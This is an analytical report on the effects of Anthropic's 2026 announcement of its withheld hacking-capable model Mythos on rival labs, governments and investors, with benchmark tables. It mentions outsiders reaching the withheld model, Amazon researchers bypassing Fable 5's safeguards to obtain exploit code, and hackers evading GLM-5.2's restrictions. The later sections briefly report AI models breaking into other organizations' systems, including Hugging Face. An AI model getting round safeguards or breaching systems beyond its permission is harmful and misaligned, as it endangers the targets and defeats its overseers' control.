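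The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's counterpart to AISI, found a clearer difference. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared several models on two hacking tests. In ExploitBench, a model receives 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and earns points for each stage of an attack it completes. CTF-Archive contains 285 difficult security puzzles. CAISI ran the American models without the outer filters that block dangerous requests in the public versions.

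| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

GPT-5.5 was at least as good as Mythos Preview at hacking puzzles but clearly worse at building exploits, the ability that had largely led Anthropic to restrict its model. So rivals took 16 days to match Mythos Preview at hacking puzzles and longer to match it at building exploits.

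Press reports in June said that China had caught up too. OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race* summarized one of them. According to that report, researchers considered GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), as good as the latest American models at finding security bugs, though weaker at other tasks.

One favourable test came from Semgrep, which sells software for finding flaws. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) tested several models on a single type of flaw, in which a website fails to check whether a user is allowed to see a record. Scores rewarded finding real flaws and penalized false alarms. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, while Claude Code scored 37% with Opus 4.6 and 28% with newer Opus models.

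Despite the title, the researchers didn't test Mythos. They warned that they had run the test only once, on one type of flaw. The software around a model affected the score much more than the choice of model did. GPT-5.5 scored 20% in an ordinary coding tool and 61% in Semgrep's system, which guided it to the relevant parts of the code.

Government testers placed GLM-5.2 further behind. CAISI judged its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reached the same conclusion for short tasks, but found that in long simulated attacks GLM-5.2 only got as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. CAISI is part of the American government, which has an interest in how Chinese models compare with American ones, but its result is more credible because British testers using different tasks mostly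 agreed.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came closer. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported that the model had finished the 32-step attack once. On average it reached step 17, compared with 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested and 28.5 for the best American models by July. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target software, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

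In August, Z.ai claimed a further advance with GLM-5.3. The company reported that the model was slightly better than Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% on ExploitBench is close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, although companies and governments may run the test differently. Semgrep repeated its own test and concluded in *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* that GLM-5.3 was catching up with the leading models but had not yet matched them.

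These dates show when companies revealed a capability, which they may have had earlier. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, said that Chinese developers might well have much better models in private. If so, the true lags are shorter than those in the table.

### What OpenAI could have changed in a few weeks

OpenAI did most of the work on GPT-5.5 before Anthropic announced Mythos. In late March, The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* reported that the company had finished pretraining a model code-named Spud, which became GPT-5.5. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. OpenAI was also closing its video app, Sora, partly to free computing power for Spud. News of Mythos could have influenced the final tuning and the release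 date, but it can't explain most of the model's capabilities.

OpenAI's restricted access programme also predated the Mythos announcement. Trusted Access for Cyber, which started in February, gives people who verify their identity a model with fewer refusals. On April 9, two days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already finalizing something similar for a small set of partners. The Decoder's *OpenAI is building a cybersecurity product for a select group of companies* noted that Axios first described this as a new model, then corrected the story to say that only a cybersecurity product would have a limited release. The original version had made it look as if two companies had independently decided that their newest models were too dangerous to sell.

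Anthropic's announcement more plausibly affected how OpenAI presented its work. In the April 14 post, OpenAI expanded Trusted Access to thousands of people and hundreds of teams, and added a top tier with access to GPT-5.4-Cyber. It also wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The post doesn't mention Anthropic, but many readers probably took this as criticism, because Anthropic had chosen its partners by hand a week earlier. Willison (2026) called GPT-5.4-Cyber "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos".

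OpenAI could have tuned GPT-5.4-Cyber within weeks, perhaps after Anthropic's plans leaked in March. But it had been adding security safeguards since GPT-5.2 and had already set up a $10 million grant programme for defenders, so it may have released a planned product at a good moment. Nothing in its post suggests that it raised its budget in response to Mythos.

A similar ambiguity surrounds GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to selected defenders on May 7. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) cited a source who said it was roughly on par with Mythos. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published the same day, said the first version was mainly meant to refuse less and that the company didn't expect it to beat ordinary GPT-5.5 on every test. The updated version, released on June 22, was both more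 capable and more permissive. OpenAI had had 11 weeks since Mythos was announced to train it further, so competition with Mythos could have played a part. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) said this release attracted much less fanfare than Anthropic's had.

In July Microsoft introduced a security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, which the newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* described as an answer to the larger security models. Microsoft was a launch partner in Project Glasswing and had had access to Mythos Preview since April. If Anthropic prompted the new product at all, Microsoft's experience with Mythos Preview may have mattered more than the public announcement.

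### Changed priorities in China

Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China, but ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* found that Chinese technology writers followed the announcement closely and that few openly doubted it. Their reactions suggest how Chinese companies might have responded.

Analysts in China at the consultancy IDC saw Project Glasswing as a threat to the country's security industry. The project's members could use Mythos to find and repair flaws in open-source software that Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies also use. Chinese security firms had to search for the same flaws without the model, which would cost more and leave their customers exposed for longer. The analysts also pointed to a shortage of AI security specialists.

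This exclusion could also create a business opportunity for Chinese firms. Chinese organizations that can't join Glasswing still need protection, and a domestic firm with a comparable tool would face little American competition. But IDC emphasized the difficulty of catching up rather than the potential revenue.

Founder Park, a Chinese publication for entrepreneurs, thought Anthropic had the main business opportunity. It joked that "collecting protection money makes money too", and imagined the company choosing whom to protect based on their values and how much they paid. It also expected lagging developers to struggle if the best models were withdrawn from public sale, because they could no longer study those models or learn from their answers. On this view, announcing a model while withholding it motivates rivals to compete but removes one way for them to catch up.

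Such commentary shows what people thought, but not whether any company moved money or staff. Z.ai's two releases are better evidence. The company launched GLM-5.2 in June without publishing any hacking scores, then two months later made hacking one of the main selling points of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's description of the model, says that both versions use the same base model. All the improvement therefore came from later training, so Z.ai had time to respond to Mythos.

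Z.ai also changed how it released GLM-5.3. It held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. Z.ai also opened a public ledger covering 2,436 flaws. These steps resemble what Anthropic did with Mythos, though on a smaller scale.

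Anthropic's example may well have influenced these arrangements, but it is less clear that it influenced the capability. Z.ai said that hacking ability had grown faster than it expected as it scaled up later training, so the company may not have set out to match Mythos. By August, Z.ai also had other reasons to emphasize security, since outsiders had praised GLM-5.2's skill at finding bugs and two governments had published tests of it.

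### Were the lags unusually short?

If Anthropic's announcement sped up its rivals, they should have matched Mythos Preview sooner than they otherwise would have. AISI found that the best open-weight models it had tested trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months. If that gap held, an open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview would have appeared between early August and early November 2026 even without the announcement. GLM-5.3 arrived in that period and, by Z.ai's own figures, nearly matched Mythos Preview.

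AISI had measured a wider gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, but the gap was already narrowing when Anthropic made its announcement. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier, in November. So DeepSeek must have released its model around April, too soon for the announcement to have had much effect.

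However, the Chinese models look early when compared with the existing trend in building exploits. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend. If open-weight models had stayed 4 to 7 months behind the trend, they would have taken 11 to 14 months to reach Mythos Preview's level, arriving between March and June 2027.

So Chinese developers may have moved faster than the old trend predicted. But GPT-5.5 had also jumped ahead of AISI's trend, and OpenAI had finished most of that model's training before the announcement. Training improvements that several companies discovered at about the same time would explain both advances. The lags are too short to support Anthropic's estimate of six to 18 months, but they don't show that the announcement shortened them.

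In late March, Anthropic accidentally released more than 500,000 lines of code from Claude Code, its programming tool, according to GeekPark, a Chinese technology publication quoted by ChinaTalk. A security researcher feared that this would help adversaries copy American advances. Any rival that sped up that spring could therefore have learned from the code as well as from the Mythos announcement.

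### Attempts to reach the model itself

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, a few people gained access to Mythos Preview without permission. They belonged to a private group on the chat service Discord that gathers information about unreleased AI models. They guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which draws on a Bloomberg report of April 21. A person working for one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have helped.

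The group proved to Bloomberg that it had access to the model with screenshots and a live demonstration. Its members described themselves as curious, and Fortune (2026) reported that they had not used the model for cyberattacks. But they had been using it regularly for two weeks and still had access when the story appeared. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond one supplier's systems.

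Such access makes withholding a model much less effective than it appears in theory. In Commey's model, sophisticated attackers need about a year on average to find a substitute for a withheld AI model. This group gained access to the original within a day, without stealing its weights or breaking through Anthropic's own defences. A criminal group that did the same would have had little reason to show a journalist, so its access might not have become public.

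The announcement probably contributed to the intrusion, but the group was already looking for unreleased models, and Mythos's name had been public since the March leak. The timing could also reflect the wider rollout that began the same day. Anthropic had shared the model with fewer outside parties before April 7, and expanding access created more places to look for it. A quiet rollout to the same organizations would have carried much of the same risk, though outsiders might have taken longer to notice.

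The publicity most clearly affected people who asked for access to Mythos, since they could not have asked without knowing that the model existed. Keegan's *China seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model*, citing The New York Times, reports that an employee of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic's representatives for the model at a closed-door meeting in Singapore. Anthropic refused. TelecomLive's *'Chinese request' to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* adds that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace had organized the meeting for unofficial talks, and that American officials believed Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

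The evidence that anyone in China obtained Mythos is much weaker. In June, Fortune (2026) described a report that the White House suspected this, but the report said it was unclear how officials had reached that view. Anthropic responded that it prohibits access from China and that the White House had never raised the matter with the company.

Another accusation concerns distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested Z.ai might have made GLM-5.2 this way, using answers from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

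If the accusation is true, Z.ai copied models that customers could buy, not the withheld Mythos Preview, and access to those models' answers mattered more than any announcement. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at building exploits. Public models refuse many hacking requests, so a developer who trains a model on their answers would presumably get few examples of exploit building.

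Criminals didn't have to steal or distil a model once capable ones were free to download. A security consultant told Axios that by late June, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's restrictions. CAISI found that the model never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks. The hackers were responding to a tool they could run themselves, so their interest is evidence about the release of GLM-5.2 but little evidence about Anthropic's announcement in April.

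## How governments responded to announced capabilities

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, American officials already knew more about it than the public did. *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*, a Bloomberg story reprinted in the Miami Herald, quotes a company official who said Anthropic had briefed senior people across the government on what the model could do for attackers and defenders. Some of the government's next actions may therefore have been a response to the briefings rather than the announcement.

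### Bankers, agencies and access

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that the two officials wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting themselves. They also urged the bankers to use Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

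The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell called the meeting "undoubtedly a reflection" of Anthropic's private talks with the government. That seems likely, since officials could hardly have read a blog post, grasped its importance and assembled the bankers within hours, even with many of the bankers already in Washington. The private talks could have led to this warning without any public announcement. But smaller banks and their software suppliers weren't at the meeting and had to learn of the danger from the news.

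Officials soon sought to use Mythos themselves. The Treasury asked for access to search its own software for flaws. A week after the announcement, Gregory Barbaccia, the chief information officer at the White House budget office, told Cabinet departments that his office was setting up protections so that they could start using a version of the model. The budget office then denied that it was giving agencies access to anything (Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies,’* (2026)). On April 17, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met officials at the White House, which was seeking wider access to the model (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026)).

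The White House was less keen on access for others, and by the end of April it had told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to give about 70 more organizations access to Mythos, citing security and a shortage of computing power (The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)).

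Two months after the announcement, the intelligence agencies had access to Mythos, but many civilian agencies did not. Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026) reports that technology officials said the White House had not briefed them and that some agencies were "arbitrarily blocked" while private companies used the model. One person familiar with the matter cautioned that access alone would not be enough, because agencies would still have to check each flaw the model found and decide what to do about it.

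### A voluntary executive order

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked an order that required AI companies to test new models for safety and share the results with the government. By May 2026, his officials were considering a review of new models. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes this reversal to Mythos. So does *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* by Rinehart (2026), who had worked on AI policy for nearly a decade and disliked the change.

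The reversal was delayed and partial. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House invited the heads of AI companies to watch Trump sign an order on May 21, then cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. David Sacks, formerly the president's adviser on AI, had called Trump that morning to object that a voluntary review could become a licensing system and help China take the lead. Trump signed a weaker version on June 2. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), it gave the government up to 30 days with a new model, down from 90 in the draft, though some in the industry had wanted 14.

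Most of the signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns the government's own defences. Agencies had 30 days to issue instructions for protecting federal networks and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse with the AI industry to coordinate how software flaws are found and patches distributed. This is a sensible response to Project Glasswing, where maintainers patched flaws far more slowly than Claude found them.

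The part of the order about new models is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out a mandatory licence. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government early access and let officials help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next.

An essay in Just Security pointed out that the 30 days run before release to these partners, not to the public. Partners could keep their privileged access indefinitely, so a company that joined the scheme might give officials lasting influence over when everyone else got the model. Frazier and Rozenshtein also worried that officials could favour some companies over others, but they thought the draft was about as mild as a serious response could be and that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

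Three days later, Trump signed a memorandum to speed up the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes the memorandum's demand that no company be able to disable or degrade an AI system that American personnel depend on for their missions. The White House was treating advanced AI as both a danger and a tool the state needed.

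### The June restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

On June 12 the Commerce Department placed both models under export controls. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required government approval before Anthropic could offer the models to foreign nationals, and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

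The directive left American citizens free to use both models. Anthropic switched them off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. But officials had already wanted a complete withdrawal. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that they had spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5. A source at the company said the government had called at 1 p.m. and given it 90 minutes to take both models down.

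The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) lists two other reported causes: general fears about hacking and a concern that someone in China had gained unauthorized access.

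Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor, reporting in *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, attackers gained nothing from the bypass that they couldn't get elsewhere. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities, but their letter gave no details, so outsiders can't judge who was right.

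On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain American organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5, which had been available to the public for three days, returned on July 1 after an absence of more than 18 days.

In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, quick warnings about misuse, and computing power for government testing and research. According to Lutnick's summary, which Rinehart quotes, Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on releases of future models. The filter is a safety measure, but the agreement on releases gives officials a say in Anthropic's business that no law defines or limits.

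### Why OpenAI's model met with silence

On June 22, while Anthropic was still negotiating, OpenAI quietly released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber that slightly outscored Mythos 5 on CyberGym. Axios noted that the release met little political resistance, and the White House didn't answer questions about the difference.

Two companies had comparable models in the same month. One had spent ten weeks publicizing the danger and had its models restricted, while the other had said much less and faced no restrictions. The comparison resembles a natural experiment, in which events rather than a researcher give similar cases different treatment. This result would be expected if the publicity caused the restrictions, but the cases also differed in several other ways.

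| Model | First users | Government action | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | the public | ban on access by foreign nationals | June 12 to 30 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | selected Glasswing partners | the same ban | June 12 to 30, eased on June 26 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, updated | selected defenders | none known | none |
| GPT-5.6 | about 20 companies | request to limit the release | June 26 to about July 8 |

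Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, having objected to contract language that would have let the military use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons (Fortune, 2026). The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth refused in early June to withdraw the label. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) also blames personality clashes for the severity of the June controls. However, the White House had led the effort to repair relations with Anthropic since the Pentagon dispute, so hostility alone does not convincingly explain the controls.

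How widely the models were released probably mattered more. Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, and anyone who got around its safeguards might be able to use the abilities of Mythos 5. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only to selected defenders. The difference in availability doesn't explain why the government also restricted Mythos 5, which had a similarly small group of users, unless officials believed the reports of Chinese access or wrote one rule for both versions.

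The head of one of the world's largest technology companies had also made a specific complaint to the government about Fable 5's safeguards. No comparable report about GPT-5.5-Cyber is known. The two models also may not have been equally capable. Their scores came from the companies and measured only the reproduction of known flaws, while Anthropic's worry in April had been about building complete attacks.

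A better comparison is between Anthropic's models. The company announced Mythos Preview in April with at least as much publicity as its June models, and for nine weeks officials mostly tried to get access to it. They opposed wider access but did not take the model away from anyone. The export controls came three days after Anthropic released a version to the public, and soon after Amazon's complaint. Publicity alone therefore wasn't enough to bring restrictions, though it may have led officials to take the complaint more seriously than one about a model they had never heard of.

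The White House's hands-off approach to OpenAI also ended almost at once. On June 25, three days after the quiet release, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reported that officials had asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners they approved. Axios called this the first time the government had preemptively asked an American company to restrict a model. OpenAI agreed and started with about 20 companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). The restrictions ended about two weeks later, when an official insisted to Axios that OpenAI had never needed permission.

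OpenAI described its limits as voluntary. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for a month, which may be why officials could ask politely. But it had also just seen what happened to Anthropic, a competitor that refused a request, and this may have helped persuade it. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how each company dealt with the White House than of the effect of publicity.

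### Allies without access

On June 22, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned business leaders that advanced AI would transform hacking within months, not years (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). The agencies named no company or model, but Satter (2026), reporting for Reuters, linked the warning to officials' growing concern about models such as Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber.

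Most of the agencies' advice was standard, as they acknowledged. They told organizations to take unnecessary systems off the internet, patch faster, replace software that no longer gets updates and rehearse for a breach. Organizations can follow this advice without knowing which flaws a model has found, so even a vague warning can help those that act on it.

European Union officials had strong legal powers but little access. A note by the law firm CMS, *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, cites Politico reporting that the EU had been largely left out of discussions about Mythos in April. It was unclear whether the European AI Office, which regulates such models, had been able to use Mythos.

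The EU's AI Office could not easily demand access to Mythos Preview, because the AI Act mainly covers models that a company places on the European market or whose output people use there. Anthropic was withholding the model from general sale, and CMS thought the company could probably rely on an exemption for research and testing. The Commission could not fine developers until August 2. Withholding the model made Anthropic's warning more believable but also kept the model largely out of reach of the regulator with the most detailed rules. Britain's AI Security Institute has relied on cooperation instead, and tested Mythos Preview as well as the safeguards on Fable 5 before its launch.

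The June controls then cut off allies who were already using Mythos to find flaws in critical systems. Access to the model was a major topic at that month's G7 summit. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Together, the announcement and the controls gave these governments more reason to build their own models, which would add competitors to the race.

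### Beijing and a model it could not get

In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had come to see Mythos as a possible offensive cyber weapon and resented Anthropic's refusal to let anyone in China use it. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* summarizes the report, which relied on unnamed sources. Chinese officials, like American ones, seem to have both feared the model and wanted access to it.

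This suspicion may have had causes other than Anthropic's announcement. Amodei has argued for keeping advanced chips out of China and has accused Alibaba of training models on Claude's answers. Washington's decision in June to cut off all foreigners would also have suggested to Beijing that the Americans regarded the model as a strategic asset.

As of August, China had taken no known action against Anthropic. Chinese officials were drafting responses in case the United States moved first, including sanctions and adding American AI companies to a restricted list. These measures would have had little effect on Anthropic, which does no business in China. China put export controls on two American rare-earth companies in June, but this was retaliation for the Pentagon's blacklisting of Alibaba and the car maker BYD. Chinese officials also wanted relations to be friendly for Xi Jinping's planned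 visit to the United States in September, so they had a reason to wait regardless of what they thought of Mythos.

### After models broke into real systems

The danger in the news changed over the summer, when AI companies disclosed that their own models had broken into other organizations' systems. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September alongside a report on Anthropic's fourth such incident. CBS found that in August the White House had completed the voluntary testing framework required by the June order, but still hadn't published it.

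On September 29 Trump published the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

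The companies had no deadlines until December, when they met the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. The companies are to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold a board review by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

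The June order mostly addresses people using a powerful model to attack American computers, the danger Anthropic had warned of in April. The September accord addresses whether companies can control their own systems, which is closer to what happened in the incidents, though the White House has not publicly linked the accord to them.

The incidents can't have created the idea of audits, however. In the week of the June order, before the companies disclosed the break-ins, two House members, one from each party, released a draft law with mandatory outside audits and incident reports (EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026)). The clearest link between an incident and a call for regulation is in California, where OpenAI asked for a stronger law after its models hacked Hugging Face.

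### Safety rules, state control and state demand

The announcement of Mythos produced all three, in unequal amounts. The evidence is strongest for state demand. Within about a week, the Treasury, the budget office and the White House were all seeking access, and reports at the time connected their interest directly to Mythos. The memorandum of June 5 then made access to advanced AI a general aim of national security policy.

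State control was the most forceful response, but its link to the announcement is weaker, since Amazon's complaint and the public release of Fable 5 came in between. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" for the June controls. Amodei had called two days earlier for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders, and Anthropic wanted a statutory process with clear criteria, but it got a letter with no technical explanation. Warning the government of a danger may make it more willing to act, but the company giving the warning can't choose how the government acts.

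Safety rules were the weakest result. The executive order and the accord are both voluntary, the tests that decide which models the order covers are classified, and the House draft had not become law. EY expected no sweeping federal AI law in 2026. The draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, so it could have displaced the disclosure duties in California and New York while adding federal ones.

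The effects of publicity are also hard to separate from those of private influence. Anthropic worked with officials on the approach behind the June order for weeks before Trump signed it. A company could brief and lobby the government in the same way without telling anyone else what its model could do. The public announcement made the most difference to those Anthropic had not briefed, including smaller banks, many civilian agencies and most foreign governments.

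## What announcements do for funding and hiring

On the *Core Memory* podcast in April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" for what it told the public about Claude Mythos Preview, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He compared it to threatening people with a bomb and then selling them a bomb shelter.

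OpenAI had faced a similar accusation in 2019, when it withheld the full GPT-2. The computer scientist Anima Anandkumar complained publicly that OpenAI was hyping its work, spreading fear and making its research hard to reproduce. Anthropic's Dario Amodei worked for OpenAI at the time. By June 2026, both companies faced the accusation. The complaint in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* was that they issued warnings, then released bigger models and filed to sell shares to the public.

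### Replies to the charge

Software makers would have needed protection even if Anthropic had built nothing, because rivals had similar models within months. The bomb-shelter comparison wrongly assumes that they would have been safe. Anthropic also gave its partners up to $100 million of free use, though that could still be good business. In *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, Nolan (2026) reported early estimates that Anthropic might later charge about five times as much for Mythos as for its previous best model. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, told her that Anthropic's work with its partners would appeal to the people who run corporate security.

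Anthropic's defenders reply that a company trying to make money would have sold the model. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much revenue it gave up. If general sales would have added a tenth to its annual revenue of about $40 billion, the nine-week wait until the release of Fable 5 cost about $700 million. The figure would be lower if Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve many customers, as Richard Whaling, a researcher at the security company Charlemagne Labs, suspected. Later that month, Anthropic denied that a lack of computing power was holding back its plan to admit more organizations.

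Even a loss of $700 million wouldn't disprove the charge, because the gain from publicity could be much larger. Anthropic's valuation rose by about $520 billion between February and May, excluding the money that new investors put in. If the announcement caused 1% of that rise, it made shareholders more than $5 billion richer.

Outside tests partly answer the accusation that Anthropic exaggerated. They confirmed much of what the company had said about building attacks, but less of what it had implied about finding flaws. Even accurate announcements could still serve as advertising, because customers have more reason to buy from a company whose claims hold up.

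OpenAI's conduct weakens Altman's criticism. It launched a restricted security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in the same month as his remarks. In August it slowed the release of its next major model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public. In September OpenAI said it would release Astra broadly but reserve its strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Either OpenAI had found a similar danger in its own model, or it had noticed how well Anthropic's approach worked, or both.

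### Revenue and valuations

AI companies usually report a run rate, the revenue they would earn in a year if their recent pace continued. Anthropic's was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $47 billion in May 2026 and over $65 billion by the end of July, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*. By October 31 it had reached $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*.

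These figures are weaker support for Altman than they appear, because Anthropic's fastest known month of growth came before it officially announced Mythos Preview on April 7. Its run rate had already reached $30 billion by the announcement, which Nolan calculated implied a 58% rise in March alone, or about $11 billion. The run rate then grew by an average of about $9 billion a month from April to July and about $5 billion a month from August to October.

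Anthropic's valuation also rose, from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, when investors put in another $65 billion and the company passed OpenAI's $852 billion, according to The State of AI. In November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. This initial public offering (IPO) of 980 million shares at $83 each raised about $81 billion, more than any previous IPO (ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026)).

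| Company and date | Run rate | Valuation | Valuation divided by run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | about $19 billion at the end of the month | $380 billion | 20 |
| Anthropic, May | $47 billion | $965 billion | 21 |
| Anthropic, November, at the IPO price | $81 billion | about $1,500 billion | 18 |
| OpenAI, spring | $25 billion in February | $852 billion | 34 |

Investors valued Anthropic at about 20 times its annualized revenue both before and after it announced Mythos, so its higher revenue is enough to explain its higher valuation. They valued OpenAI at a higher multiple, although it had announced nothing comparable. This comparison between the companies is rough because they calculate annualized revenue differently.

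The announcement could still have helped in ways the table can't show. It may have brought in some of the new revenue. It may also have made investors more enthusiastic and so kept the ratio from falling, since they usually pay less for each dollar of revenue as growth slows.

Sales of coding tools explain more of the growth. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) put annual recurring revenue from Claude Code at $2.5 billion and rising, and its share of the market for business coding at 54%. Customers had built the tool into the systems they use to test and release software, which made it hard to replace. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers.

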